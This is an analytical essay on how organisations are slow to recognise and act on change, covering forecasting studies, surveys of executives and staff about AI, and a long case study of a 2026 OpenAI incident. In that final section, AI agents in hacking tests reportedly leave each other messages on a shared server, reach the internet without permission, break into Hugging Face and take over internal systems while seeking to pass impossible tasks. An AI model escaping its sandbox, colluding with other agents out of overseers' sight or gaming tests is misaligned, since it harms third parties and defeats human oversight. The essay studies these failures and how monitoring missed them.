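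He also says that a longer study might have found change. A year or so is short compared with the Rock Island's 14 years. By the time he finished the thesis, many firms had cut back sharply, and some national chains were creating separate brands for first-time buyers and for expensive homes.

### Drug companies and fibre optics

The most direct way to test whether early recognition leads to early action is to follow many firms facing the same new technology. *Discontinuities and senior management* (Kaplan, Murray and Henderson, 2003) used 23 years of data to study how 15 large drug companies responded to biotechnology, which uses living cells and genes to discover and make medicines. It examined whether a company's response depended on how far its senior team had recognised the technology's importance. After allowing for several other explanations, the paper concluded that recognition "may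 be an important predictor of action".

In *Cognition and Renewal* (2009), J. P. Eggers and Sarah Kaplan studied when communications technology firms began selling fibre-optic products. They used a hazard rate model, which estimates the chance that a firm not yet in a market will enter it in the next period. Firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid attention to the new technology and the industry it affected, and later when their chief executives concentrated on existing technologies. Attention to fibre optics may also have had a larger effect in firms already oriented towards that industry.

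These results fit the idea that leaders who understand a technology early act on it early, but they would also fit the idea that leaders write about a technology because they have already decided to pursue it. Suppose a board decides in 1980 to fund a biotechnology laboratory. The chief executive praises biotechnology in his 1981 letter, and the laboratory files its first patents in 1984. A researcher comparing letters with patents would find that recognition came three years before action, even though the board made its decision before the letter. The finding about existing technologies has the same weakness, because a chief executive with no plans to enter fibre optics would naturally write about something else.

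Another possibility is that leaders notice whatever their firms are paid or equipped to pursue. *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives* (Kaplan, 2008) examined later investment in optical technology at 71 communications firms and found that the chief executive's beliefs, the firm's capabilities and its incentives each mattered separately. This is evidence against Arrow's argument that incentives explain everything. It is less decisive than it sounds, because Kaplan and Henderson had argued in 2005 that beliefs and incentives develop together, and a statistical model can separate the two only in firms where they differ.

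A change in the law gives researchers a clearer starting point than a new technology, because no affected firm can easily miss it. *Organizational stress and mental models*, a dissertation, examined how six drug companies responded to the 1962 amendments to American drug law, which required them to prove that their medicines worked. It used company actions to identify changes in strategy and cause maps to identify changes in belief, to test whether one came before the other. Barr and Huff (1997), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, also studied six drug companies to explain why firms respond to change at different times. As their title suggests, seeing a change is not enough to make a firm respond. They call the study exploratory because it covered only six companies.

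*Looking out of the window & into the mirror* (2022) describes managerial attention as a key part of research into how established firms react to new technologies, and traces this work to a 1997 theory by William Ocasio.

### What managers know about their own firms

All these studies investigate what managers believed. They provide less evidence on whether the managers had the basic facts right, and readers could easily assume that they did.

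In *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (2003), John Mezias and William Starbuck asked managers about facts such as the sales of their own business units and compared the answers with records. Many answers were badly wrong, and managers whose work involved a subject were not reliably more accurate about it than their colleagues.

A mistaken belief about past results can look like interpretation lag. Suppose a manager thinks her unit sold $100 million last year, when it sold $130 million. If she sees this year's figure of $120 million, she will conclude that the unit is growing, while a colleague who knows last year's figure will see a decline. Her understanding of how the business works may be up to date, but someone studying her letters would see only that she was optimistic in a bad year, not that she had the wrong sales figure.

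Large errors don't always lead to bad decisions. Barr and colleagues cite Karl Weick's suggestion that people with an incorrect model can still act correctly, and may then improve the model by seeing what happens. For example, a manager who wrongly thinks her unit is growing might hire more salespeople, which could be what the shrinking unit needs.

### Early recognition, early action and survival

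The evidence that early recognition and early action go together is fairly good. It comes from railroads, drug companies and communications firms, and from methods ranging from a close reading of 50 letters to statistical models of dozens of firms. The evidence that recognition causes action is weaker, because chief executives' beliefs were not randomly assigned and a new chief executive often brings a new belief and a new plan at the same time. The estate agents add little evidence about causation because neither their beliefs nor their strategies changed much.

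Noticing a development predicts action much less well than connecting poor results to the company's own actions. The Rock Island's managers mentioned trucks in 1950, just as Kodak in 1978 forecast the end of film. A researcher who only counted mentions of trucks would have put the Rock Island among the early firms, but its managers did not connect poor results to what the company itself did until 1964.

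The evidence on survival is thinner. In a 1990 study, Richard D'Aveni and Ian MacMillan compared letters to shareholders written during a slump in demand by 57 companies that went bankrupt and 57 similar companies that survived. The survivors' leaders paid more attention to customers and demand. However, a company close to bankruptcy has to write about its creditors, so its neglect of customers might have been a result of its trouble as well as a cause.

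Early action can also be a mistake. Researchers chose to study biotechnology and fibre optics partly because these technologies turned out to matter, so their samples leave out companies whose leaders were early to recognise a technology that came to nothing. Even a technology that works can ruin an early investor. Nortel, a Canadian maker of communications equipment, invested heavily in optical networks in the late 1990s and suffered enormous losses when demand collapsed in 2001. It went bankrupt in 2009, although an accounting scandal had also damaged it.

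Whether a company counts as having survived may depend on when a study ends. The North Western changed its explanation in 1956, but it didn't consistently out-earn the Rock Island until 1963, and it fell behind again in 1969. A study that ended in 1960 would have found that the company with updated beliefs was earning nothing while the one with outdated beliefs was still making money. The North Western also ceased to be independent in 1995, when it was bought by the Union Pacific, the railroad the Rock Island had hoped to join.

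## Who misjudges AI progress: forecasters, executives and staff

Letters to shareholders show what managers believed, but unlike forecasts, they seldom contain a number we can later check. If someone forecasts the same quantity several times and we then learn the outcome, we can measure how slowly they updated without having to decide how a sensible person would have read the news.

### A test for slow updating

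Suppose forecasters say in spring that inflation next year will be 2%, then raise their forecast to 2.5% in summer. Inflation turns out to be 3.1%, so the revised forecast was still 0.6 points too low. One such case could be bad luck. But if outcomes are usually above the new forecast after an upward revision and below it after a downward one, the forecasters are revising their forecasts too little.

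Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a regression, which fits a line through many pairs of errors and revisions:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − previous forecast)

Both forecasts must be for the same target, such as inflation in a particular year. If forecasters use all available information well, the slope b is zero, because their revisions can't help predict their remaining errors. A positive slope means they underreact to news, and a negative slope means they overreact.

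The model behind the test assumes that each forecaster sees a noisy version of the facts. In this model, the slope b equals (1 − k)/k, where k is the adjustment rate, and the same formula gives the lag behind a steady trend. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of American inflation, which makes k about 0.45. The forecasters closed a little less than half the gap each quarter. At that rate, they would run between three and four months behind a quantity that rose steadily.

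The slope can be positive even when nobody misreads the evidence. In the noisy-information model, forecasters make the best use they can of poor data, and they revise slowly because each new figure is unreliable. The slope would also be positive if everyone read the news perfectly but only some looked at it each quarter. The test therefore measures information lag and interpretation lag together.

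A consensus forecast can also underreact to news when the individual forecasters do not. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the method to both individual and consensus forecasts and found that individuals typically overreacted to news while the consensus underreacted.

To see how both can be true, suppose that a figure has risen by 10 points and that each of many forecasters sees only her own noisy indicator of it. The indicators are so unreliable that each forecaster should change her forecast by a fifth of the change her indicator shows, but she changes it by two fifths. A forecaster whose indicator shows a rise of 20 points therefore raises her forecast by 8 when she should have raised it by 4. Across the group the noise cancels out, so the average indicator shows the true rise of 10 and the average forecast goes up by 4.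 That is still 6 points short, because no forecaster has seen the others' indicators. If they had all adjusted by a fifth, the average forecast would have gone up by only 2.

Something similar could happen in a company where 30 teams each try a coding agent on a few jobs. Each team may be too excited or too gloomy about its results while the company's average opinion barely changes. Telling every team to react more strongly would make the average opinion change faster, but it would make each team's judgement worse. Pooling the results would help with both problems.

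### How forecasts of AI have done

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from the industry and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. That gap alone doesn't show whether the panel underestimates progress or the leaders, who have products to sell, overestimate it.

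Several of the outcomes now known were higher than forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) singled this result out as especially surprising, which is a reason to be careful with it. The tournament had 172 questions, and someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of a hundred unrelated outcomes should expect two or three of them to happen.

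A second miss in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance. One wave of the newer panel covered AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that recent scores on a coding benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks, suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

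The third case concerns a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In the fictional company's table, this year's coding agent has an 80% time horizon of one hour.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

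The public's median was already too low, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median would be too low once any model did about 10% better than Mythos. But anyone who answered before 8 May hadn't seen the new figure, so some of this error is information lag.

The forecasts also imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months, since it grows from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months. If that continued, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But when asked directly about eight hours, the median expert gave it an even chance by 2030. Even if the horizon grew by the same number of hours each month, it would get there in 2028. That was the median superforecaster's answer, and the public's median answer was 2037.

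This looks like exponential growth bias, but the experts may expect progress to slow. The two medians may also come from different people. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask each forecaster for year-by-year predictions.

The panel has not run long enough for the error-on-revision test, which needs many revisions and an outcome for each, but it has produced one good pair of forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. If the experts adjust as slowly as the inflation forecasters did, their rise of 0.20 implies another 0.24 to come. Nobody can check this until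 2040, and even then people will have to agree on a score.

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, after the same nine months of AI news. Individual changes largely cancelled out in the average, as may have happened with Hodgkinson's estate agents.

It is hard to tell from forecasts alone how people interpret evidence, because the forecasters may have read different things. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters the same set of hypothetical results and asked what each would imply for the speed of AI progress and its effects on society. Any differences in their answers must therefore come from how they read the results and what they believed before. The question matters because people disagree significantly about what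 measurements of AI's research ability imply. Eighteen people are too few to show which groups read such results differently, but a company could put the same questions to its board and its engineers.

### What executives and workers report

Commercial surveys generally find that executives rate AI's results higher than their staff do. The consulting firm Section asked 5,000 white-collar workers how much time AI saved them each week. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that 40% of non-managers answered none, compared with 2% of executives. More than 12 hours was the answer of 19% of executives and 2% of non-managers.

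Section's figures concern people's own time, so they do not show that executives are wrong about their employees' work. Someone who spends her week reading reports and drafting messages may save hours, while a specialist in the same company saves none. One designer who makes websites accessible to visually impaired people said AI had repeatedly given him completely wrong solutions. Using AI, another worker spent all afternoon on a half-hour coding task but took only 20 minutes on a task he had expected to take days.

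Asana, which sells software for managing work, surveyed 300 executives and 700 office workers in Australia about their organisations in July and August 2026. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that executives gave their organisations 75.2 out of 100 for putting AI to work, while workers gave 58.2. *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a gap of 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones.

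A wider gap in large organisations is what we would expect if bad news gets lost on its way up. But Asana sampled the two groups separately, so its executives and workers needn't come from the same companies, and nobody audited the scores. Executives' answers about their own knowledge are better evidence. 61% of them said leadership had full visibility into day-to-day AI use, but only 36% of workers agreed. Yet 72% of executives said that staff used AI tools the organisation hadn't approved, so at least 33% must have said both. These executives may know all about the unapproved tools, or they may count partial knowledge as full visibility.

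A third commercial survey, by the research and media company Charter, asked 5,002 American office workers who use AI whether they trusted it more than their own judgement. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of workers without managerial duties said they did. Charter didn't measure whether the executives follow AI's advice when a decision matters. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that AI is good at executive summaries but less good at the specific problems ordinary staff face. If so, both groups could be judging their own experience correctly.

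The best evidence comes from economists who worked with central banks. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The economists also put the same questions about AI's effects to about 3,000 American employees. American executives expected larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years than the employees did. The executives also expected AI to cut jobs over that period, while the employees expected it to add them.

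| What people were judging | Executives | Staff | Who ran the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share saying AI saves them no time | 2% | 40% | Section (commercial) |
| How well their organisation uses AI, out of 100 | 75.2 | 58.2 | Asana (commercial) |
| Share trusting AI above their own judgement | 32.8% | 16.3% | Charter (commercial) |
| AI's effect on productivity over the next three years | +2.3% | +0.9% | Economists and central banks (US answers) |
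| AI's effect on employment over the next three years | −1.2% | +0.5% | Economists and central banks (US answers) |

The answers about the past don't match the commercial surveys. Roughly nine in ten executives across the four countries said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years, while American employees thought it had moderately raised both. Staff were therefore more positive than executives about results to date, and the executives' optimism was about the future.

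Yotzov and colleagues trust the executives' predictions partly because the same people forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly well. But in one set of about 36,000 forecasts, an executive who predicted 10 points more sales growth than another got only about 5 points more on average. This exaggeration resembles the overreaction Bordalo and colleagues found in individuals, though careless answers would produce it too. It doesn't show that the average forecast is too high, because the errors of overly optimistic and overly pessimistic executives can cancel out.

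During 2025, British executives came to expect larger effects from AI on their firms. Early in the year, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the turn of the year, they expected 1.9% and 1.4%. These changes can't be used directly in the error-on-revision test, because the later forecasts covered a three-year period that began about nine months after the first.

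### Why their answers might differ

Some apparent disagreement comes from counting different things. Allen (2026) compares three surveys from late 2025 in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. About 18% of American firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

Three very different figures for AI adoption can all be right at once. Imagine ten firms, one with 900 employees and nine with 10 each. Only the big firm uses AI, and half its staff use it. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 45% of workers use it and 91% work at a firm that has adopted it. An executive who quotes the last figure and an employee who quotes the second could argue about how widely AI is used while agreeing on all the facts.

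Allen thinks such differences in counting explain most of the gap between the surveys, but he says people may also be giving the answers they think others want. When generative AI was new and companies worried about its security, people may have been reluctant to admit using it. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to report using it to improve efficiency. He cites the gap that Yotzov and colleagues found between leaders and workers as relevant, but says this explanation needs more research.

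IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* describes a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis of nearly 500,000 earnings-call transcripts. AI's share of the sentences about productivity rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025, and executives often described the gains as still to come. An executive who has promised investors a gain has an incentive to report one in surveys, so her answers are weaker evidence of what she believes.

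Executives' estimates of AI's effects can be inconsistent. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives. Asked directly, the executives put AI's contribution to productivity in 2025 at 1.8% on average. But their estimates of AI's effects on revenue and staffing implied a gain of only about 0.6%, according to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The direct estimates may be inflated, or people may be getting more done in ways that haven't yet brought in revenue.

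Firms have been more reliable at predicting their own actions. At the start of 2025, around 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau they planned to be using AI within six months. Allen notes that the adoption rate was in line with that by the end of June. Managers decide whether their firm buys a tool but have much less control over what it achieves.

### Capability, usefulness and danger

The executive in the invented company expected too little of the coding agent, whereas the executives in these surveys mostly expect more of AI than their staff do. One person could fit both descriptions, because what AI can do, what it is worth to a firm and how dangerous it is are separate questions, and a leader may underestimate one and overestimate another.

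Evidence about one question is often poor evidence about the others. The executives who saw no effect on productivity, for example, learned little about what AI can do. American employees in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If it made them twice as productive during those hours, a 40-hour week would yield 41.8 hours' worth of work, a gain of 4.5%. A firm could easily miss that among everything else that changes its sales in three years. Most firms would have noticed little so far whether or not AI could handle half-day jobs unsupervised, so flat productivity has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. An executive who treats it as proof that AI can't do much is underestimating AI's capability by judging it from how little people use it.

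Technology executives can make the opposite mistake. Elliott described some who use AI to build a prototype over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it into a working product quickly. They are right that AI can build the prototype, but they overestimate how much of the remaining work it removes. Their teams are better placed to see this because they do that work.

People's views about AI's dangers also vary independently of their other views about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in the panel's next wave, experts and superforecasters judged a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. People can consistently expect both large benefits and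 a disaster. Lab employees who sign open letters about AI's risks may likewise have great faith in its capabilities.

Surveys of mood are a poor guide to what people expect from AI. About two thirds of ordinary workers in Section's survey felt anxious or overwhelmed about AI, while nearly three quarters of executives felt excited. An anxious worker might fear an accident, losing her job or having to take more compulsory training, and an excited executive might think any of these likely or unlikely.

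A single decision can depend on all three beliefs. If the engineer gives the coding agent the file permissions it lacked in the half-day trials, the agent will become far more useful without any change to the model, but it will also be able to overwrite files it can't change now. The engineer may know better than anyone what the agent can do and still underestimate how much a bad overwrite would harm the company.

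## What AI labs made of early signs in 2026

OpenAI, the AI lab that makes ChatGPT, faced the engineer's problem on a far larger scale in the summer of 2026, when it tested how well its newest models could hack. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left each other messages on one of its servers, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the tests. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this behaviour more than six weeks earlier, but the company didn't realise its agents were behind the attack until 20 July.

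Most of what we know about the staff's side comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a shorter public version, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates in this table are from the technical report.

| 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
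| 27 June | An alarm about a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 4–6 July | The server failed, and responders found an unauthorised administrator-level takeover | They rebuilt the server and blocked the known way in |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
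| 19 July | An alarm about odd use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

### One team's sighting in late May

OpenAI describes the earliest sighting in a single sentence about an unnamed internal team, and we don't know what the team made of what it saw or whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet, but a team can know something that the company's leaders don't. Daft and Weick argue that a small group at the top interprets events for the whole organisation, and as far as we know, that group had not yet received the evidence. The leaders of incident response were still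 unaware of the message board on 5 July, so for them the delay of about 40 days was information lag.

The team may have had some interpretation lag too. Models in training often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who regularly fixes such cheats could easily have seen a note on a server as another one. OpenAI also trains some models to message each other through an approved tool, so agents writing to agents wasn't strange in itself. The internet access is harder to dismiss, because somebody had decided that those agents shouldn't have it.

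Acting on this sighting might have changed a lot. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June. This model appears to have later driven the break-in. According to the technical report, its agents had trained while the message board and the internet access were available. If OpenAI had closed both in the two weeks after the sighting, the model would have had less chance to learn to use them. It might still have learned something similar elsewhere, because OpenAI later found other cases of improvised messaging in training.

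### The alarm on 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They also found that the agents were using a server as a message board and to move around the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

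Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff "determined" that the test could continue, while OpenAI writes that they "advised" it. If they only advised it, somebody else may have made the decision after reading a one-line summary of their advice. Like the director with the board slide, that person would not have been able to tell from a summary how worried to be.

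The technical report contains the advice but not the reasons. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to look like an attack. Suppose (all these figures are invented) that the staff initially put the chance that the agents had gone seriously out of bounds at 5%. If such a scan happens in 95% of out-of-bounds runs and 80% of other runs, seeing it should raise their estimate only to about 6%. If a message board appears in 30% of out-of-bounds runs and 1% of others, and the two signs are independent, finding the board should then raise the estimate from 6% to about 65%. Someone who thinks "it's only the hacking test" has a good explanation for the scan but not for the message board.

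Responders close to the evidence had both facts and still judged that the test could run. This doesn't fit the usual story, in which engineers understand the evidence and distant leaders don't. It looks like interpretation lag among technical staff, lasting 23 days if we count to 20 July. But the responders may have understood the evidence well and thought the results worth the risk. We would need their messages from that day to know which.

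Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents that broke in belonged to runs OpenAI launched after 7 July, and they used a different flaw in the server. Stopping the run would have helped only if it had led someone to ask, before the next batch started, why agents in a hacking test were writing to each other.

The shorter public version mentions the May sighting but not the 27 June alarm, so someone who read only that version would count one missed sign instead of two. But it is blunter about the failure, as OpenAI concedes there that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas the technical report uses "could have". Both versions note that this judgement was made in hindsight.

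### A repair in early July

The server went down late on 4 July, after days of heavy use by agents. OpenAI opened a security incident once responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. Responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. According to the technical report's timestamps, a rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after the incident began. By the standards of an ordinary intrusion, the response was quick and competent.

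Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI had read the takeover as evidence about the server, but it was also evidence about the models. An outside intruder who finds a route blocked may give up or attack someone else. OpenAI was about to put tens of thousands of agents next to the same software and give them tasks that many of them couldn't do, and agents that had found one unknown flaw might well find another.

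OpenAI says that "the existence of the improvised message board" and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Not knowing about the board was information lag, because the team in May knew about it, and so did the responders on 27 June, eight days before. Missing the significance of the communication would have been interpretation lag if the leaders had known about the board. Since they didn't, information lag probably accounts for most of what they missed. A security leader who knew only about a flaw and a takeover could reasonably have fixed the flaw and carried on.

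The division of work at OpenAI may explain why the information didn't spread. Henderson and Clark found that engineers organised around a product's parts stop noticing facts that involve several parts at once. OpenAI had security staff, who look for security flaws and stolen accounts, and alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue what their makers intend. The security staff could close the incident without asking why the agents had acted as they did. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

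The repair involved rebuilding the server, which also cleared the message board, the most obvious clue. OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage, so from 5 July it had a record of what the agents had written to each other, but anyone who looked at the working server would no longer find those messages.

OpenAI's own test results also contained a possible warning. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found after the break-in that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI had counted the unsolved tasks in June, it could have suspected that it was setting very persistent agents to work on problems with no honest solution. The count wouldn't have been conclusive, since a task that no model has solved may just be hard, and the test is partly meant to find hard tasks.

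This is the clearest early case in which a correct reading of the evidence would have changed the outcome. OpenAI had stopped the tests and had to decide when to restart them. If it had waited until someone had read the old message board, the break-in would not have happened that week.

### Writing to Hugging Face as a customer

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's notice described an autonomous system of agents that ran thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison dates the enquiry to 16 July.

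Companies routinely send an enquiry like OpenAI's when a supplier announces a breach, and the person who sent it may have had nothing to do with testing agents. Many criminals now have access to AI agents, so the announcement didn't point only to OpenAI. The enquiry therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI couldn't imagine being the attacker.

The enquiry shows how much depended on facts that other people in the company held. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security manager reads the notice and puts the chance that her own company's agents did it at 1%. Then she hears about the sighting in May. If her agents were responsible, there might be a 90% chance that somebody had already seen some of them on the internet without permission, and if they weren't, perhaps 5%. The likelihood ratio is 18, which raises her estimate from 1% to about 15%. A 15% chance of having attacked another company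 is easily enough to justify searching the logs, which she had little reason to do before she heard about the sighting.

Hugging Face had suffered most of the harm by 17 July, but most of the harm to OpenAI came later. OpenAI's agents went on attacking the company's own systems and took full control of a research cluster on 19 July, which a search on the 17th might have prevented.

### The alarm that stopped the tests

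Just after noon (UTC) on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts connected with the server. Responders again traced it to ExploitGym. This time they began shutting the tests down five and a half hours after the alarm.

They had therefore made opposite decisions about the same test three weeks apart. The news from Hugging Face doesn't explain the change, because by OpenAI's account nobody yet had any indication that it was related to the test. The responders may have learned from the takeover in early July, but the second alarm was also more serious, since the agents were gaining control of cloud systems and reading stored passwords. As with Midway after Pearl Harbor, both the evidence and people's picture of the danger had changed, so we can't separate their effects. The day of the week doesn't explain the change either, because both alarms came on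 a weekend (Saturday 27 June and Sunday 19 July), when there may have been few colleagues to ask.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's discovery that it was the culprit "a stunning turn of events". Each company had held only part of the evidence, and OpenAI understood its own part within hours of seeing what Hugging Face had found.

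Tom's Hardware counts ten days before OpenAI told Hugging Face whose models were responsible, apparently from 11 July to OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on 20 July. Eight of the ten days passed before the alarm on 19 July, one more before OpenAI made the connection, and another before it told the public. On that count, nearly all of the delay was information lag. But any single figure for the delay depends on a judgement about which sign should have been enough, because the discovery also came 23 days after the alarm on 27 June and about 55 days after the sighting in late May.

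OpenAI's public description of the event kept changing after the facts were broadly known. OpenAI (2026) titled its first notice, published on 21 July, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Five weeks later, it called the same incident a "warning shot" and wrote about the possibility of losing control of AI systems. Staff may have reached that view well before they published it. A company's first statement about a break-in usually goes through lawyers, so it is not a reliable guide to what its staff believe.

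OpenAI took a few more days to act fully on what it had learned. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model behind the break-in, and on 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running.

### Two employees' emails

Top executives at OpenAI also received a warning, months before the break-in. Two employees wrote to them that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Reporters who had seen internal emails described the exchange on 29 September in The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The two employees say that no extra security followed.

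OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied in general terms that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development.

These executives seem to have chosen speed over caution. They received the warning, so information lag doesn't explain their decision, and their answer doesn't suggest that they read the warning differently from the people who sent it. They gave a reason for going ahead anyway and, at least in the part of the exchange that the Times describes, didn't claim that the monitoring was adequate.

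An outdated belief could still be behind such a choice. An executive who is sure that the sandbox will hold can treat monitoring as an extra to add when there is time, but one who thinks the agents may well get out can't. The technical report offers some support for the idea that executives trusted the sandbox, since OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". To find out, someone would have to ask the executives how likely they thought an escape was when they answered the emails. An answer of 1% would mean that the schedule was a sensible reason given their estimate and that the estimate was the mistake, while 20% would mean that they understood the danger and accepted it.

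The warning was about how much the company would see if an agent misbehaved, and it contained no evidence that any had. Once executives learned that monitoring was limited, they should have been less reassured by each later week of testing that found no problems.

Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had software that checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flags anything suspicious, but it wasn't running on these tests. According to OpenAI, the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too generous. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour in old records. If the deployed version has the same improvements, it would be expected to do well on the incident used to develop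 them. An alert also might not have stopped the break-in, because on-call staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

Hindsight also affects how we read the emails. The two employees were right, and reporters had reason to look for people who had been right. Executives at a company growing as fast as OpenAI presumably get many warnings, some about dangers that never materialise. We don't know how many other warnings they set aside in the same months or how those turned out, so we can't say how much more attention this one deserved when it arrived.

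It is also unclear whether "leaders" means the same people in both accounts. OpenAI's technical report refers to the leaders responsible for incident response, while the Times refers to top executives. Employees told the Times that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive wasn't closely involved, but it is still unclear who answered the emails. If different people were involved, one group knew that monitoring was weak, another knew that the server had a security hole, and neither knew about the message board.

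### What outsiders could check

OpenAI is the main source on what its own staff knew, and it has reasons to prefer some versions to others. Admitting that information failed to reach leaders is embarrassing, but less so than admitting that leaders had the information and went ahead.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can't settle this, because it covers only the agents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. Nor did it include checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they examined dated from 7 July or later.

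In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. METR's account largely supports the second claim, but adds that OpenAI invited its team back twice and supplied more records after the team pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR also says its team knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

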